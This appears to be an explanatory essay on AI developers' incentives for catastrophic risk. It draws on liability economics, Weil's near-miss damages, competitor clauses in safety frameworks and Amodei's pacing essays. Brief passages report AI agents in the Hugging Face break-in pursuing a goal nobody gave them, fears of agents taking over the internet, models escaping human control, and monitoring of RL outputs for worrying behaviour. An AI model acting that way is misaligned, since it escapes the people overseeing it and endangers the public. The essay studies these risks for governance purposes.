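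OpenAI's slowdown in August was closer to a delay in research. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company followed its two-week pause with smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It waited longer to allow some larger reinforcement learning runs (training by trial, error and reward) for future versions of Astra. The largest was still on hold on August 18 and restarted on August 28.

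The stricter controls may delay OpenAI more than the pause did. OpenAI now requires monitoring of all text its most capable models produce during reinforcement learning, and aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying behavior. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that this adds about 20% to the computing power needed. If a company's compute doubles every six months, needing 20% more for all its work would permanently set it back about seven weeks. The true figure is lower, because the requirement doesn't cover all of OpenAI's work. But unlike the two-week pause, the added computing applies to each new run, and a rival without such monitoring doesn't need it.

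OpenAI's rivals do not seem to have slowed their model releases to match. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) observed on September 3 that OpenAI had fallen behind the release pace of its competitors and of open-weight developers. Even so, a few weeks of lost training did not visibly weaken OpenAI's position. That same day, OpenAI claimed to have overtaken Anthropic.

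## How firms in other industries treat harm they do not fully bear

No developer has yet had to pay for an AI catastrophe, so there is no evidence from the AI industry of how a company would price one. Oil drillers and chemical makers can also cause more damage than they will ever pay for, and economists have measured how such firms behave when the law makes them bear a larger or smaller share of it.

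### The judgment-proof problem

A firm is judgment-proof if it can't pay everything a court orders it to pay. In an example from *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986), someone with $30,000 treats an accident that creates $100,000 of liability the same as one that creates $30,000, because either would take everything they have.

Suppose a developer is worth $100 billion and has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected loss to society is $100 billion. The developer can lose only what it owns, so its own expected loss is $1 billion. Courts can usually reduce the hazard externality by making a company pay for harm to others, but here they could recover only a hundredth of the damage.

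As a result, the developer would pay no more than $500 million for a safety program that halved the risk, although the program would be worth $50 billion to society. It would also start a project that earned it $2 billion, even if the expected damage were $100 billion. Shavell's own example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

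The liability rule affects how much care such a firm takes. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than it should have. Suppose proper care would cost the developer $800 million and halve the 1% risk. Under strict liability, that care would reduce the developer's expected payments by only $500 million, so it wouldn't take it. Under negligence, the same care would remove all of its liability and save it $1 billion, so it would. But a court has to know what proper care is, and nobody has settled that for frontier AI. A careful developer would also have no liability for the remaining risk, so it would still take on too many dangerous projects.

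A judgment-proof firm will not buy insurance voluntarily either. Full cover would cost the developer at least $100 billion, and 99% of the premium would pay for losses that victims would otherwise bear. A government can require insurance, and Texas did something close to this with its oil producers.

### Texas makes drillers post bonds

When a well stops producing, its operator should seal it with cement to keep oil and salt water out of the groundwater. This costs thousands of dollars, and a small operator could avoid the bill by going out of business. In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every operator to post a bond. Most small firms bought one from an insurer, which promised to pay the state, up to a limit, for any environmental costs the firm left behind. Insurers charged more to firms with poor safety records or weak finances.

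Texas phased in the rule between March 2002 and February 2003, requiring each firm to comply when it next renewed its annual license. The state had assigned the renewal months, so firms that had to comply early were much like those that could wait. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) therefore compares the two groups' output in the same month.

The rule drove an extra five to seven percent of firms out of the industry in its first year, nearly all of them small. The table uses estimates from Boomhower's online appendix for firms that were already producing before 1997.

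| Firms by size | Left in the year before | Left in the year the rule took effect | Left in the year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

Output fell by about 5% among the smallest 80% of firms when the rule began to apply to them. Most production moved to larger firms with better environmental records.

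Firms that left the industry after the rule took effect abandoned 65% fewer unsealed wells per site they had operated. Violations of water protection rules fell by 25%, though the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) notes that large drillers' violations did not change meaningfully. Blowouts, in which a crew loses control of the pressure in a well, fell by 69% relative to the number of active rigs.

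The evidence on accidents is weaker than the evidence on firms leaving because it compares Texas before and after the law, and something else could have changed at the same time. When Boomhower used neighboring Louisiana as a comparison, the estimated fall in blowouts was 51%, with a wide margin of error. Still, small firms changed most, as Shavell's theory predicts, since they had the least to lose before the rule.

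A large firm can also escape a cost by selling the asset that carries it. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) summarizes a study by Boomhower and two colleagues, covering hundreds of thousands of wells in four states. Five years after a large firm sold an idle well to a small one, the well was about nine percentage points less likely to be sealed than an idle well that a large firm had kept. Small firms can run old wells more cheaply, which explains some sales, but the pattern also fits large firms passing cleanup bills to buyers who may go bankrupt before paying.

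### A court ruling protects parent companies

A company can get similar protection by putting a dangerous activity in a subsidiary. If the subsidiary fails, the parent normally loses only what it invested. In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2020) measured what happened when the US Supreme Court strengthened this protection.

American law makes the owners and operators of toxic sites pay to clean them up. Before 1998, some federal appeals courts held a parent company liable as an operator if it controlled its subsidiary, or could have. Others held it liable only in rare cases, such as fraud. That year, the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests in *United States v. Bestfoods*. The ruling gave parent companies in about half the country new protection and changed little for the rest.

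Akey and Appel compared plants in the two areas from 1994 to 2003, matching plants that had the same parent and plants that used the same chemicals. In the five years after the ruling, plants whose parents gained protection released 5–9% more toxic waste into the ground than the comparison plants. They also made 15–17% fewer changes to their production processes to reduce pollution. Output and employment did not measurably rise, so the plants seem to have polluted more because they took less care. The extra pollution was concentrated in subsidiaries closer to insolvency, where the parent's protection was most likely to matter.

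The effect is much smaller than the one in Texas, probably because the ruling changed less. It mattered only if a subsidiary couldn't pay for its own cleanup, and other laws still governed how working plants disposed of their waste.

A later ruling, the 2008 *Apex Oil* decision, had the opposite effect. It made some cleanup costs survive bankruptcy, which left less money for a failed firm's lenders. *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022) finds that lenders then charged affected firms more, and that those close to bankruptcy released less of the pollutants the ruling covered. An AI developer that depends on borrowed money could face the same pressure, but only if its lenders expected its accidents to cost them money.

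### DuPont decides to keep polluting

For six decades, DuPont released PFOA, a toxic chemical it used to make Teflon, into the air, soil and water around its plant in West Virginia. The company was large and not close to bankruptcy. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2017) reconstructed its decision to pollute from internal documents that came out in court.

By 1984 DuPont knew that PFOA was toxic, did not break down and built up in human blood. It had also just found the chemical in local drinking water. At a meeting that May, executives considered giving up PFOA or adding equipment to limit the pollution. They decided against both and doubled production. In 2017 DuPont settled some 3,500 claims for $670 million, and Shapira and Zingales put the total cost to the company at around a billion dollars.

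Skipping the equipment may still have been the more profitable choice. At ordinary rates of return, a billion dollars due in 2017 was worth $100 million in 1984. Shapira and Zingales (2026), in the published version of the article, calculate that it was profitable as long as the chance of being caught and punished was below 19%. By the same arithmetic, if the billion had been due at once, the threshold would have been about 2%.

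Nobody knows what probability the executives had in mind. Shapira and Zingales doubt it was above 19%, because only a series of unlikely events exposed the company. The case began when a farming family near the plant lost its cattle and found a lawyer willing to sue. By the time the story reached the press, the executives of the 1980s had died, retired or moved on, and news coverage didn't mention them.

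This single case can't show how often companies make such choices, and the documents show real uncertainty about how much PFOA was safe. But Shapira and Zingales picked DuPont because its reputation and wealth made it an unlikely offender, so the case shows that a company can find it profitable to cause damage even when it has enough money to pay for it.

### How far this carries over to AI

Frontier developers are far larger than Texas drillers, but the judgment-proof problem depends on a firm's size relative to the damage it could do. A driller in the middle of the Texas industry took in between $86,000 and $251,000 a year. According to Boomhower (2015), in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*, a blowout can cost tens of millions of dollars. Even a $10 million blowout would cost at least about 40 times such a firm's yearly revenue. In the example above, the damage is 100 times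 what the developer is worth, so the developer is in the position of a small driller.

For harm that leaves courts and governments standing, such as a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals and power grids, a developer should therefore also tend to do too little about damage it can't pay for or that nobody is likely to trace to it. The studies don't show how far short its efforts would fall. The measured effects range from a few percent to more than half, depending on how much the law changed, and all concern familiar hazards whose costs insurers and courts could estimate.

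Extinction differs from these cases because the people who decide would lose everything too. When a drilling company goes bankrupt, its owner and shareholders keep their homes, savings and lives. An investor with 1% of their wealth in an AI developer would lose that 1% if an accident bankrupted it, but would lose all their wealth and their life in an extinction. In this respect, judging developers by how polluters behave probably overstates how reckless they would be about extinction. The overstatement may be modest, because in the earlier calculation executives' fear of death removed only part of the incentive to race.

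The other difference makes matters worse, because no court would remain after an extinction to enforce a judgment. DuPont's executives had at least some reason to fear a lawsuit, but the threat of liability for extinction adds nothing to whatever fear the developer already has. Compulsory insurance fails for the same reason, since an insurer that will never receive a claim for extinction has no reason to include that risk in the premium.

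### Charging for near misses

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposes making AI developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that when an AI system causes a limited harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court should also charge the developer for the larger risk. It would do so using punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensating the victims. American courts usually reserve these for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would allow them without either. He would also make developers strictly liable and require them to carry insurance.

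Suppose the $100 billion developer instead has a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. Society's expected loss is $10 billion and the developer's is $100 million, which leaves $9.9 billion of expected harm that no court could collect afterwards. If the same carelessness also causes an average of 20 smaller accidents along the way, each doing $100 million of harm, punitive damages of $495 million per accident would cover that gap. The developer could afford that, and it would have a reason to fix the problem after the first accident, if not before. Only the developer at fault would pay, so the charge wouldn't cancel out as the shared loss does in Tan's model.

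The main reply is that a dangerous system may cause no near misses before the catastrophe, in which case the developer pays nothing. If the chance of one such accident were only 10%, the award would have to be $99 billion, almost everything the developer owns. It would also be 990 times the harm done, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards above single-digit multiples of the compensation would be constitutional.

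A near miss also has to reveal something about the larger danger. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, a court applying Weil's rule would have had to decide how likely the same failings were to end in disaster. No expert witness could reliably tell a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people from a one-in-a-billion chance. Yet at $10 million a life, close to the figures American agencies use, the first is worth $80 billion and the second $80 million.

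Large awards would also give developers a reason to hide accidents. Shapira and Zingales warn that heavier penalties can lead companies to suppress more information. They propose letting insiders bring environmental cases on the government's behalf, which normally entitles the insider to a share of the money recovered. A similar rule for AI could reward an engineer who reported a near miss the company kept quiet.

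Insurance would help with the timing, because an insurer that had to cover punitive damages would charge for likely near misses before any happened. A developer that had merely been lucky so far would still pay. But Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that compulsory insurance improves care only when insurers can observe how careful a firm is, and weakens the incentive to take care when they can't. An AI insurer would need access to the developer's training runs and safety tests. Even then, it would charge only for the kinds of failure that show up first as smaller accidents. If a system behaved well until it was powerful enough to do irreversible harm, its developer would have paid neither damages nor premiums for that danger.

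## How AI companies weigh their own risk against their rivals'

An AI developer has to decide how much risk to take even if no court could make it pay for a catastrophe. Most frontier developers publish a safety framework, which lists the dangers they test for, the safeguards they plan to use and when they would hold a model back. These frameworks are good evidence of what the companies say they consider when deciding, but weaker evidence of what they will do, because each company wrote its own framework and can rewrite it.

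### Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. If a model reached a given level of dangerous capability, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards ready. If they weren't ready, the company had to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models," as quoted by PC Gamer.

The promise always had an exception, which Anthropic later widened. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) trace its history in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. From October 2024, it might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to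 reach a dangerous capability without equivalent ones, on the grounds that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It would also have to acknowledge the overall danger and urge the US government to act. A reckless rival could therefore have released Anthropic from its promise well before the company dropped it on February 24, 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has one list of safeguards that Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its rivals do, and another that it thinks the whole industry should adopt but that it "cannot commit to following" alone. Under the industry list, a developer whose AI can automate research should make a strong case that no government could steal its models and that not even its own chief executive could use them to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own list for the same level of AI includes ambitious security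 research, complete logs of important development work, alignment tests and an outside review.

Anthropic's main reason for changing its policy is a collective action problem. The old policy aimed to make the risk from Anthropic's own models acceptable, whatever other developers did. The company now argues that society should care about total risk. It says that if one careful developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

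This argument applies only to a pause long enough for a developer to lose its place at the frontier. Later the same year, Anthropic paused for a few weeks, which was too short for the argument to apply. The argument also depends on how much safer Anthropic is than its rivals, which the policy doesn't estimate.

In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) gave practical reasons as well. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the models were safe, but the tests were too weak to persuade anyone else that the models were dangerous. A slower laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had done little, and some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. RAND, an American research institute, judged in a report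 that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the future safeguards so loosely that it was sure to meet them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that being honest about such constraints is better than making commitments nobody will follow. It also warns that other companies could use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

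### Promises that depend on competitors

Version 3.0 still commits Anthropic to delay in some circumstances. An appendix describes these circumstances and uses "highly capable" to mean that a model could dramatically speed up AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
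| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has a strong argument that risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall care, and to delay until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, the first promise is a leader's promise to slow down until a rival catches up, and the second is a firm's promise to keep to a safe pace if its rivals do. Neither covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, that kind of race is the most dangerous, because a leader with a small lead gives up nearly all its safety to stay in front. The second promise also no longer holds if even one company is careless.

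Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February. On April 2 the company added that it might pause even in situations the appendix does not cover, and called this a clarification. In the current wording, Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer. The later revisions gave more power over outside reviews to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. They also changed the thresholds for biological weapons and automated research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, and the company's policy page still listed it as current on December 2.

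The threshold for automated research matters most here because it determines which models count as highly capable. To meet it in February, a model had to be able to compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Under version 3.4, the threshold is met if Anthropic's models can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that automation could plausibly explain. The second test would not be met if AI tools greatly sped up research but other obstacles slowed it by as much.

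Anthropic told investors on November 10 that it had met this threshold, as Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. It based the judgment on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not reached the threshold.

The announcement seems to trigger the appendix, which means Anthropic has reached the level of capability for which it wrote these promises, but it doesn't seem to create any duty to delay. Anthropic can hardly have clear evidence that no competitor is close, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that AI had begun to speed up its own development across the industry. There is also no strong evidence that every competitor has catastrophic risk under control.

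### Anthropic's test of its own marginal risk

Anthropic also has a procedure for when it thinks the industry's total risk is high but wants to go ahead because its own contribution is small. It must then publish how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what good would come of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. The company also promises to say when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other companies' models.

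On paper, Anthropic asks whether the benefits to the world justify the risks, whereas a developer in Gan's model considers only its own possible losses. This test would remove the hazard externality if the company applied it faithfully. Board members and executives with shares in Anthropic have a financial reason not to, which is why the Trust's approval could matter.

Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as a comparison with the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". A weakness of this baseline is that some of those risks may be avoidable, because Anthropic's own speed can make its rivals hurry.

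### Similar clauses at other companies

By October 2025, 13 organizations had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the frameworks compared the company's own risk with the risk from competitors' models, explicitly or by implication. The most detailed clause is in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It allows OpenAI to adjust the safeguards it requires of itself if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to back this up.

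OpenAI's clause lets it weaken safeguards it would otherwise have to use. Anthropic's current appendix differs because Anthropic no longer promises to use the strictest safeguards on its own, so it has less to weaken. OpenAI requires itself to keep its safeguards stronger than the careless rival's, but that standard falls whenever the rival's does.

The other four clauses are vaguer.

| Company and version | How other companies' models enter the decision |
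|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | It may apply weaker security to a model that is no more capable than public models with weaker security |
| Meta, February 2025 | A model reaches the "critical" level only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | It considers how much a model adds to the tools already available, including open-weight models |
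| Amazon, February 2025 | It considers how much a model adds to public research and existing tools, which may include other models |

In February 2025, Google DeepMind said its adoption of some protocols depended on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. It removed that statement in September but kept the view that its recommendations would have little social value unless the whole field applied them.

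Meta's definition has the same problem as the case of the two gunmen. Suppose two companies each release a model that could guide a terrorist through making a weapon, and either model alone would be enough. Removing only one model would not prevent the attack, so under a literal reading neither is critical. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies its definition in practice.

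### When matching a rival leaves total risk unchanged

Companies that lower their safeguards to match a rival's assume that anyone those safeguards would have stopped can get the same help elsewhere. Williams and colleagues say that, for deliberate misuse, this is true only if attackers know about the more dangerous model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two models together. Switching may be hard if the more dangerous model is open-weight and needs special hardware. The researchers consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold, because attackers could combine the models' different strengths.

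Suppose 100 people want help with a biological weapon. Eighty of them use a careful company's model, whose safeguards stop 99% of such requests, and 20 use a careless company's model, whose safeguards stop half. If nobody switches, about 11 people get help. If the careful company relaxes its safeguards until they stop only 60%, still a larger share than its rival's stop, and again nobody switches, 42 people get help.

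If everyone tries both models, about 50 people get help before the change, because the careless company turns away only half. Relaxing the careful company's safeguards adds no risk if the people it lets through are the same ones its rival lets through. But if the two sets of safeguards fail independently, the number who get help rises from about 50 to 70. OpenAI's clause would forbid this increase if OpenAI could measure it.

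Accidents depend even less on what a rival has released. If a chatbot sometimes encourages suicide, the harm grows with the number of vulnerable people who use it. A second company that weakens its protections exposes its own users to a new danger.

Williams and colleagues give an example in which each risky model has a 1% chance of escaping human control. Adding a second model roughly doubles the risk. If both escaped, they might also exchange code or strategies, which would make the combination worse than the sum of the two. A second model adds no risk only in the extreme case where both would escape for exactly the same reason.

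A company also has to know how dangerous its rival's model is and how well the rival protects it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether its own model had passed the threshold for stricter safeguards. Outsiders know even less, because companies keep some safeguards secret and may exaggerate their models' abilities. Joint testing, which OpenAI and Anthropic have tried, helps. But a company under commercial pressure has a reason to overrate its own safeguards and underrate its rival's, and both mistakes make it easier to justify relaxing its own.

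These objections don't apply equally to every safeguard. If a powerful model is already free to download and anyone can remove its protections in an afternoon, another company probably protects almost nobody by restricting a weaker model with no special strengths. Williams and colleagues accept that comparing a model with some baseline is usually sensible, but they doubt that a competitor's worst behavior is the right one. They point out that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

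### How permitted increases add up

Matching can lower standards suddenly. If several companies have clauses like OpenAI's, one careless release could lead them all to relax their safeguards at about the same time. Matching can also lower standards gradually, through the "boiling frog" effect described earlier, in which regulators or companies compare each increase in risk only with the one before.

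The effect is worse when the permitted increase is a proportion of the existing risk. Suppose total risk is 5% and every company accepts any change that raises the total by no more than a tenth. The first change can add half a percentage point. After ten increases of that proportion, total risk is 13%, and the next company may add 1.3 points under the same rule. Neither OpenAI's framework nor Anthropic's old one defined how large an increase had to be before it counted as "meaningful" or stopped being "small".

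The AI researcher David Krueger makes a similar objection to developers who defend themselves by saying they add little risk. If ten developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is about 9.6%, and each developer adds about 0.9 percentage points to the risk from the other nine. Each can truthfully claim to add less than one point, but if the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, that is still about 73 million expected deaths per developer.

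Krueger also argues that other developers' recklessness is no excuse for one's own. This is a moral claim that the arithmetic alone can't settle. In the example of ten developers, each one makes the world measurably more dangerous, so even someone who judges acts only by their consequences has a reason to object. The case is harder when the cause is entirely shared, because a developer can then correctly say that its withdrawal would change nothing.

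Parfit argued that an act that makes nobody worse off can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. The relevant group is the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. Suppose three developers use the same unsafe method, and its use by any one of them is enough to cause the catastrophe. Preventing it would require all three to act differently, so all three belong to the group. On this view, each acts wrongly even though each has a marginal risk of zero.

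But not everyone who builds AI is to blame under this principle. A fourth developer whose method was safe would not belong to the group, because the other three could prevent the harm without it. The fourth developer would lose this defense if it had made the others race. Also, a developer usually doesn't know beforehand whether its own method is safe.

Courts sometimes reason in a similar way. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who was employed at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all five liable. An AI company could be in a particularly weak position if it had recognized a danger, protected against it and then removed the protection because a rival had none, since it couldn't claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

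### A careful developer's defense

Anthropic defends itself by arguing that its presence makes the world safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the risk depends on how developers train, test and restrict their models, and that building AI is not like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He concludes that a company that does these things well can reduce the overall risk "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist."

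As in the earlier example of a safer entrant, this is possible if the company is sufficiently safer than the rivals it displaces and doesn't make everyone hurry too much. Amodei adds a third effect, which he calls a "race to the top". Anthropic asks people who accept its job offers to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them. He says the other companies almost always become more interested in a practice after a few of these conversations. If rivals then become more careful, a developer can lower total risk even when it doesn't win.

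Amodei concedes that leading gives a company more influence over its rivals but also speeds up the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) uses this concession to argue that Anthropic, by trying to lead, draws other companies into a race for superintelligence as well as a race for better safety. That is a poor trade if even the best safety practices are inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes. Amodei says that a company can still encourage better practices from second place, although less effectively, so Anthropic could keep part of the benefit while speeding up the field less.

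The published frameworks offer some evidence on both sides. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own in 2023, and that governments in California, New York and Europe later required something comparable. But clauses making exceptions for competitors also spread. Anthropic widened its clause in October 2024, and by the end of April 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI had added them to frameworks that previously had none. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had also published frameworks by then that took other models into account. The timing can't show whether these companies copied Anthropic or all of them were responding to the same competition.

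Some critics reject Anthropic's account of itself. In November 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against dangerous AI, published a statement titled "Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement". The institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, criticize the company for racing toward AI that can build itself, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

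The statement and Amodei's defense are partly about different things, because a company can be safer than its rivals and still be reckless. If Anthropic's models carried a 10% risk of catastrophe and its rivals' carried 20%, Anthropic might lower total risk by winning, but a 10% risk would still not be safe. How much Anthropic has sped up the race matters to both sides, but nobody has measured it.

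### What Anthropic does and what it asks of others

In June 2026 Anthropic explained that it would not pause alone because a pause by one company would change who leads without starting the wider deliberation it thought the world needed (Quartz, 2026). It said a credible slowdown would require several well-funded developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and to be able to check that the others had stopped. Anthropic thought this would be harder than arms control, because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo and a developer that cheated could take the lead.

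Later that summer, Anthropic paused some of its training after incidents with its own models, Nolan reported. This is consistent with the June statement, which concerned a general pause in development, but it shows that Anthropic considers some delays worthwhile even without any assurance from rivals.

In September Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that companies had to improve AI more slowly. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because it was helping to build its successors, and that the break-in at Hugging Face had shown how a group of agents could pursue a goal nobody had given them. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak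 to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan had three steps, and Anthropic committed only to the first, giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Under the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with government support where competition law might prevent this. The third was coordination with authoritarian governments. Evaluators don't slow a developer down by themselves, but they would let rivals and governments check whether it had slowed down. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that such checks can make restraint stable.

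The White House Accord of September 29 gave the industry a common agreement but did not limit the pace of development. It contains only voluntary safety controls, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Amodei says it also encouraged steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord may make each month of development safer. But a developer considering restraint most needs to know whether its rivals will slow down, and the accord gives it no reason to expect that they will.

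Amodei's second essay, published on November 30, proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and broader measures to pace frontier AI development. It also lists steps that Anthropic had already taken, which the table shows separately from the proposals.

| Measure | What Anthropic does itself | What Amodei asks of governments and other developers |
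|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Has begun working with them | A legal requirement for every frontier developer |
| A wait before a new model helps to build the next | 14 days, as an experiment | Perhaps 60 to 90 days for a much stronger model |
| Slower training | Delayed one model by at least six weeks | Limits on pace that apply to all, and power for the government to block risky training |
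| Slower release | Paused the general release of some advanced models | Risk assessments and outside tests |

The largest of these steps is the six-week delay to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had forced the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If the delay carried through to all of Anthropic's later models and rivals carried on as before, total risk would fall by about one percentage point under Gan's baseline figures.

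The 14-day wait is likely to do much less. It applies only to models that advance the frontier, and only to their use in research on making future models more capable. If Anthropic trained four such models a year, the waits would add up to 56 days, but its researchers would lose far less than 56 days of progress because they could keep using the previous model. The wait is about a sixth to a quarter as long as the one Amodei would like the law to require. That gap fits his view that a company can show more restraint when its rivals have to do the same.

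In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reports a pause in releases. The pause keeps models away from the public but doesn't by itself slow the research behind them.

Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, with responsibility divided according to fault. This is closer to negligence than to the strict liability Weil proposes, so a careful developer would pay nothing for the remaining risk. Amodei agrees that liability alone can't keep AI safe.

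He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. This fits his argument, because a careful developer would then be no safer than a careless one and would only speed up the race. Anthropic's decision to continue therefore depends on its own judgment of how hard it is to build AI safely.

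None of the new steps appears in version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy. To change that policy, Anthropic must get its board's approval, consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and publish the changes. It could shorten the 14-day wait or cancel the next delay without doing any of this. Amodei says the company hopes to formalize the steps over time.
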